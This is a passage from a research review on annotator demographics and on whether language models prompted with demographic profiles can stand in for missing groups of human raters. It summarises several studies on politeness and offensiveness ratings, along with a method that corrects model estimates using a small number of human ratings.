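Kraft and colleagues collected their own annotators' personal details in a separate questionnaire with its own consent form. They published only a summary, which says that the annotators were aged 25 to 60, came from five countries and were roughly one third women. A summary like this protects people well, but nobody can use it to compare men's labels with women's. A compromise is to publish labels with broad age bands and only the traits that later researchers are likely to need, and to share finer details only with researchers who agree not to identify anyone.

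### Language models as stand-ins for missing groups

Instead of recruiting older people or women, researchers could ask a language model to answer as a 65-year-old woman would. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) compared the effect of giving models demographic profiles with that of giving them irrelevant details, such as a house number or a favourite colour. Unlike earlier studies, it found notable effects of gender, race and age on the ratings of GPT-4o and Claude. But a model's answers can change without getting closer to those of the people it is supposed to represent.

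Sun, Pei and colleagues (2025) made that comparison for nine models in *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, using POPQUORN's politeness and offensiveness ratings. Naming a gender or an ethnic group in the question sometimes brought a model's answer closer to that group's average and sometimes moved it further away. For example, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 predicted Black annotators' politeness ratings less accurately when the question identified the rater as Black.

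Xu and colleagues are more optimistic and conclude that simulated ratings match human ones moderately well. But for politeness, the best of the four models they tested was off by 0.93 points on average, while always guessing the average rating would have been off by only 0.85. For offensiveness, the same model did better than guessing the average, with an average error of 0.78 points compared with 0.82. Adding simulated politeness ratings to the training data of their own model did not clearly improve it.

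Occhipinti and colleagues explain how a profile can seem to help without capturing a group's views. Without a profile, the 23 openly available models they tested rated the politeness of emails much lower than people did, at about 2.5 compared with 3.3 on the five-point scale. Adding a profile tended to raise the ratings, which brought them closer to almost any group's. But only five of 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction that the group differed from the average. For example, Asian annotators rated emails about 0.11 points below the average, but the Asian profile raised the ratings of models trained to follow instructions by about 0.12 points.

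Profiles can also create differences that don't exist. In the study, women rated the offensiveness of comments almost exactly as the average annotator did, but the same kind of model raised its ratings by about 0.16 points when asked to answer as a woman. Someone who used the model's ratings to replace missing ratings from women would report a gender gap that came entirely from the model.

Using a model without a profile doesn't make up for missing older annotators either, because most of the instruction-trained models were closest to the youngest annotators by default. Larger models matched people better overall, but they gained no more from a profile than smaller ones did.

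Mehrotra and colleagues tested stronger models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. They asked GPT-5.2 to rate comments as members of different age groups would, then calculated confidence intervals for each group's average offensiveness rating. At least 90% of the intervals should have contained the true average, but only 13% did. The model did much better on politeness, though only 85% of its intervals for people aged 50 and over contained the true average. More capable models released since then may do better.

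Mehrotra and colleagues' own method instead collects a limited number of human ratings, measures how far the model's ratings are from them, and corrects the model's estimate for each group. It also collects more human ratings from the groups that the model predicts worst. In the politeness test, it collected an average of 12.2 ratings from people aged 50 and over, compared with 9.2 with even sampling. To keep the uneven sampling from distorting the results, the method weights each human rating by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a rating with a one in ten chance counts ten times. On offensiveness, the corrected intervals contained the true average 95% of the time.

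This is a promising way to stretch a small budget, but it still needs some annotators from every group. The "true" averages in the test also came from POPQUORN's own annotators, so the method corrects the model's mistakes about those people but not any difference between them and other Americans. With a panel like the six VideoNorms annotators, researchers would have no labels from older people to correct the model or check how well it imitates a 60-year-old.
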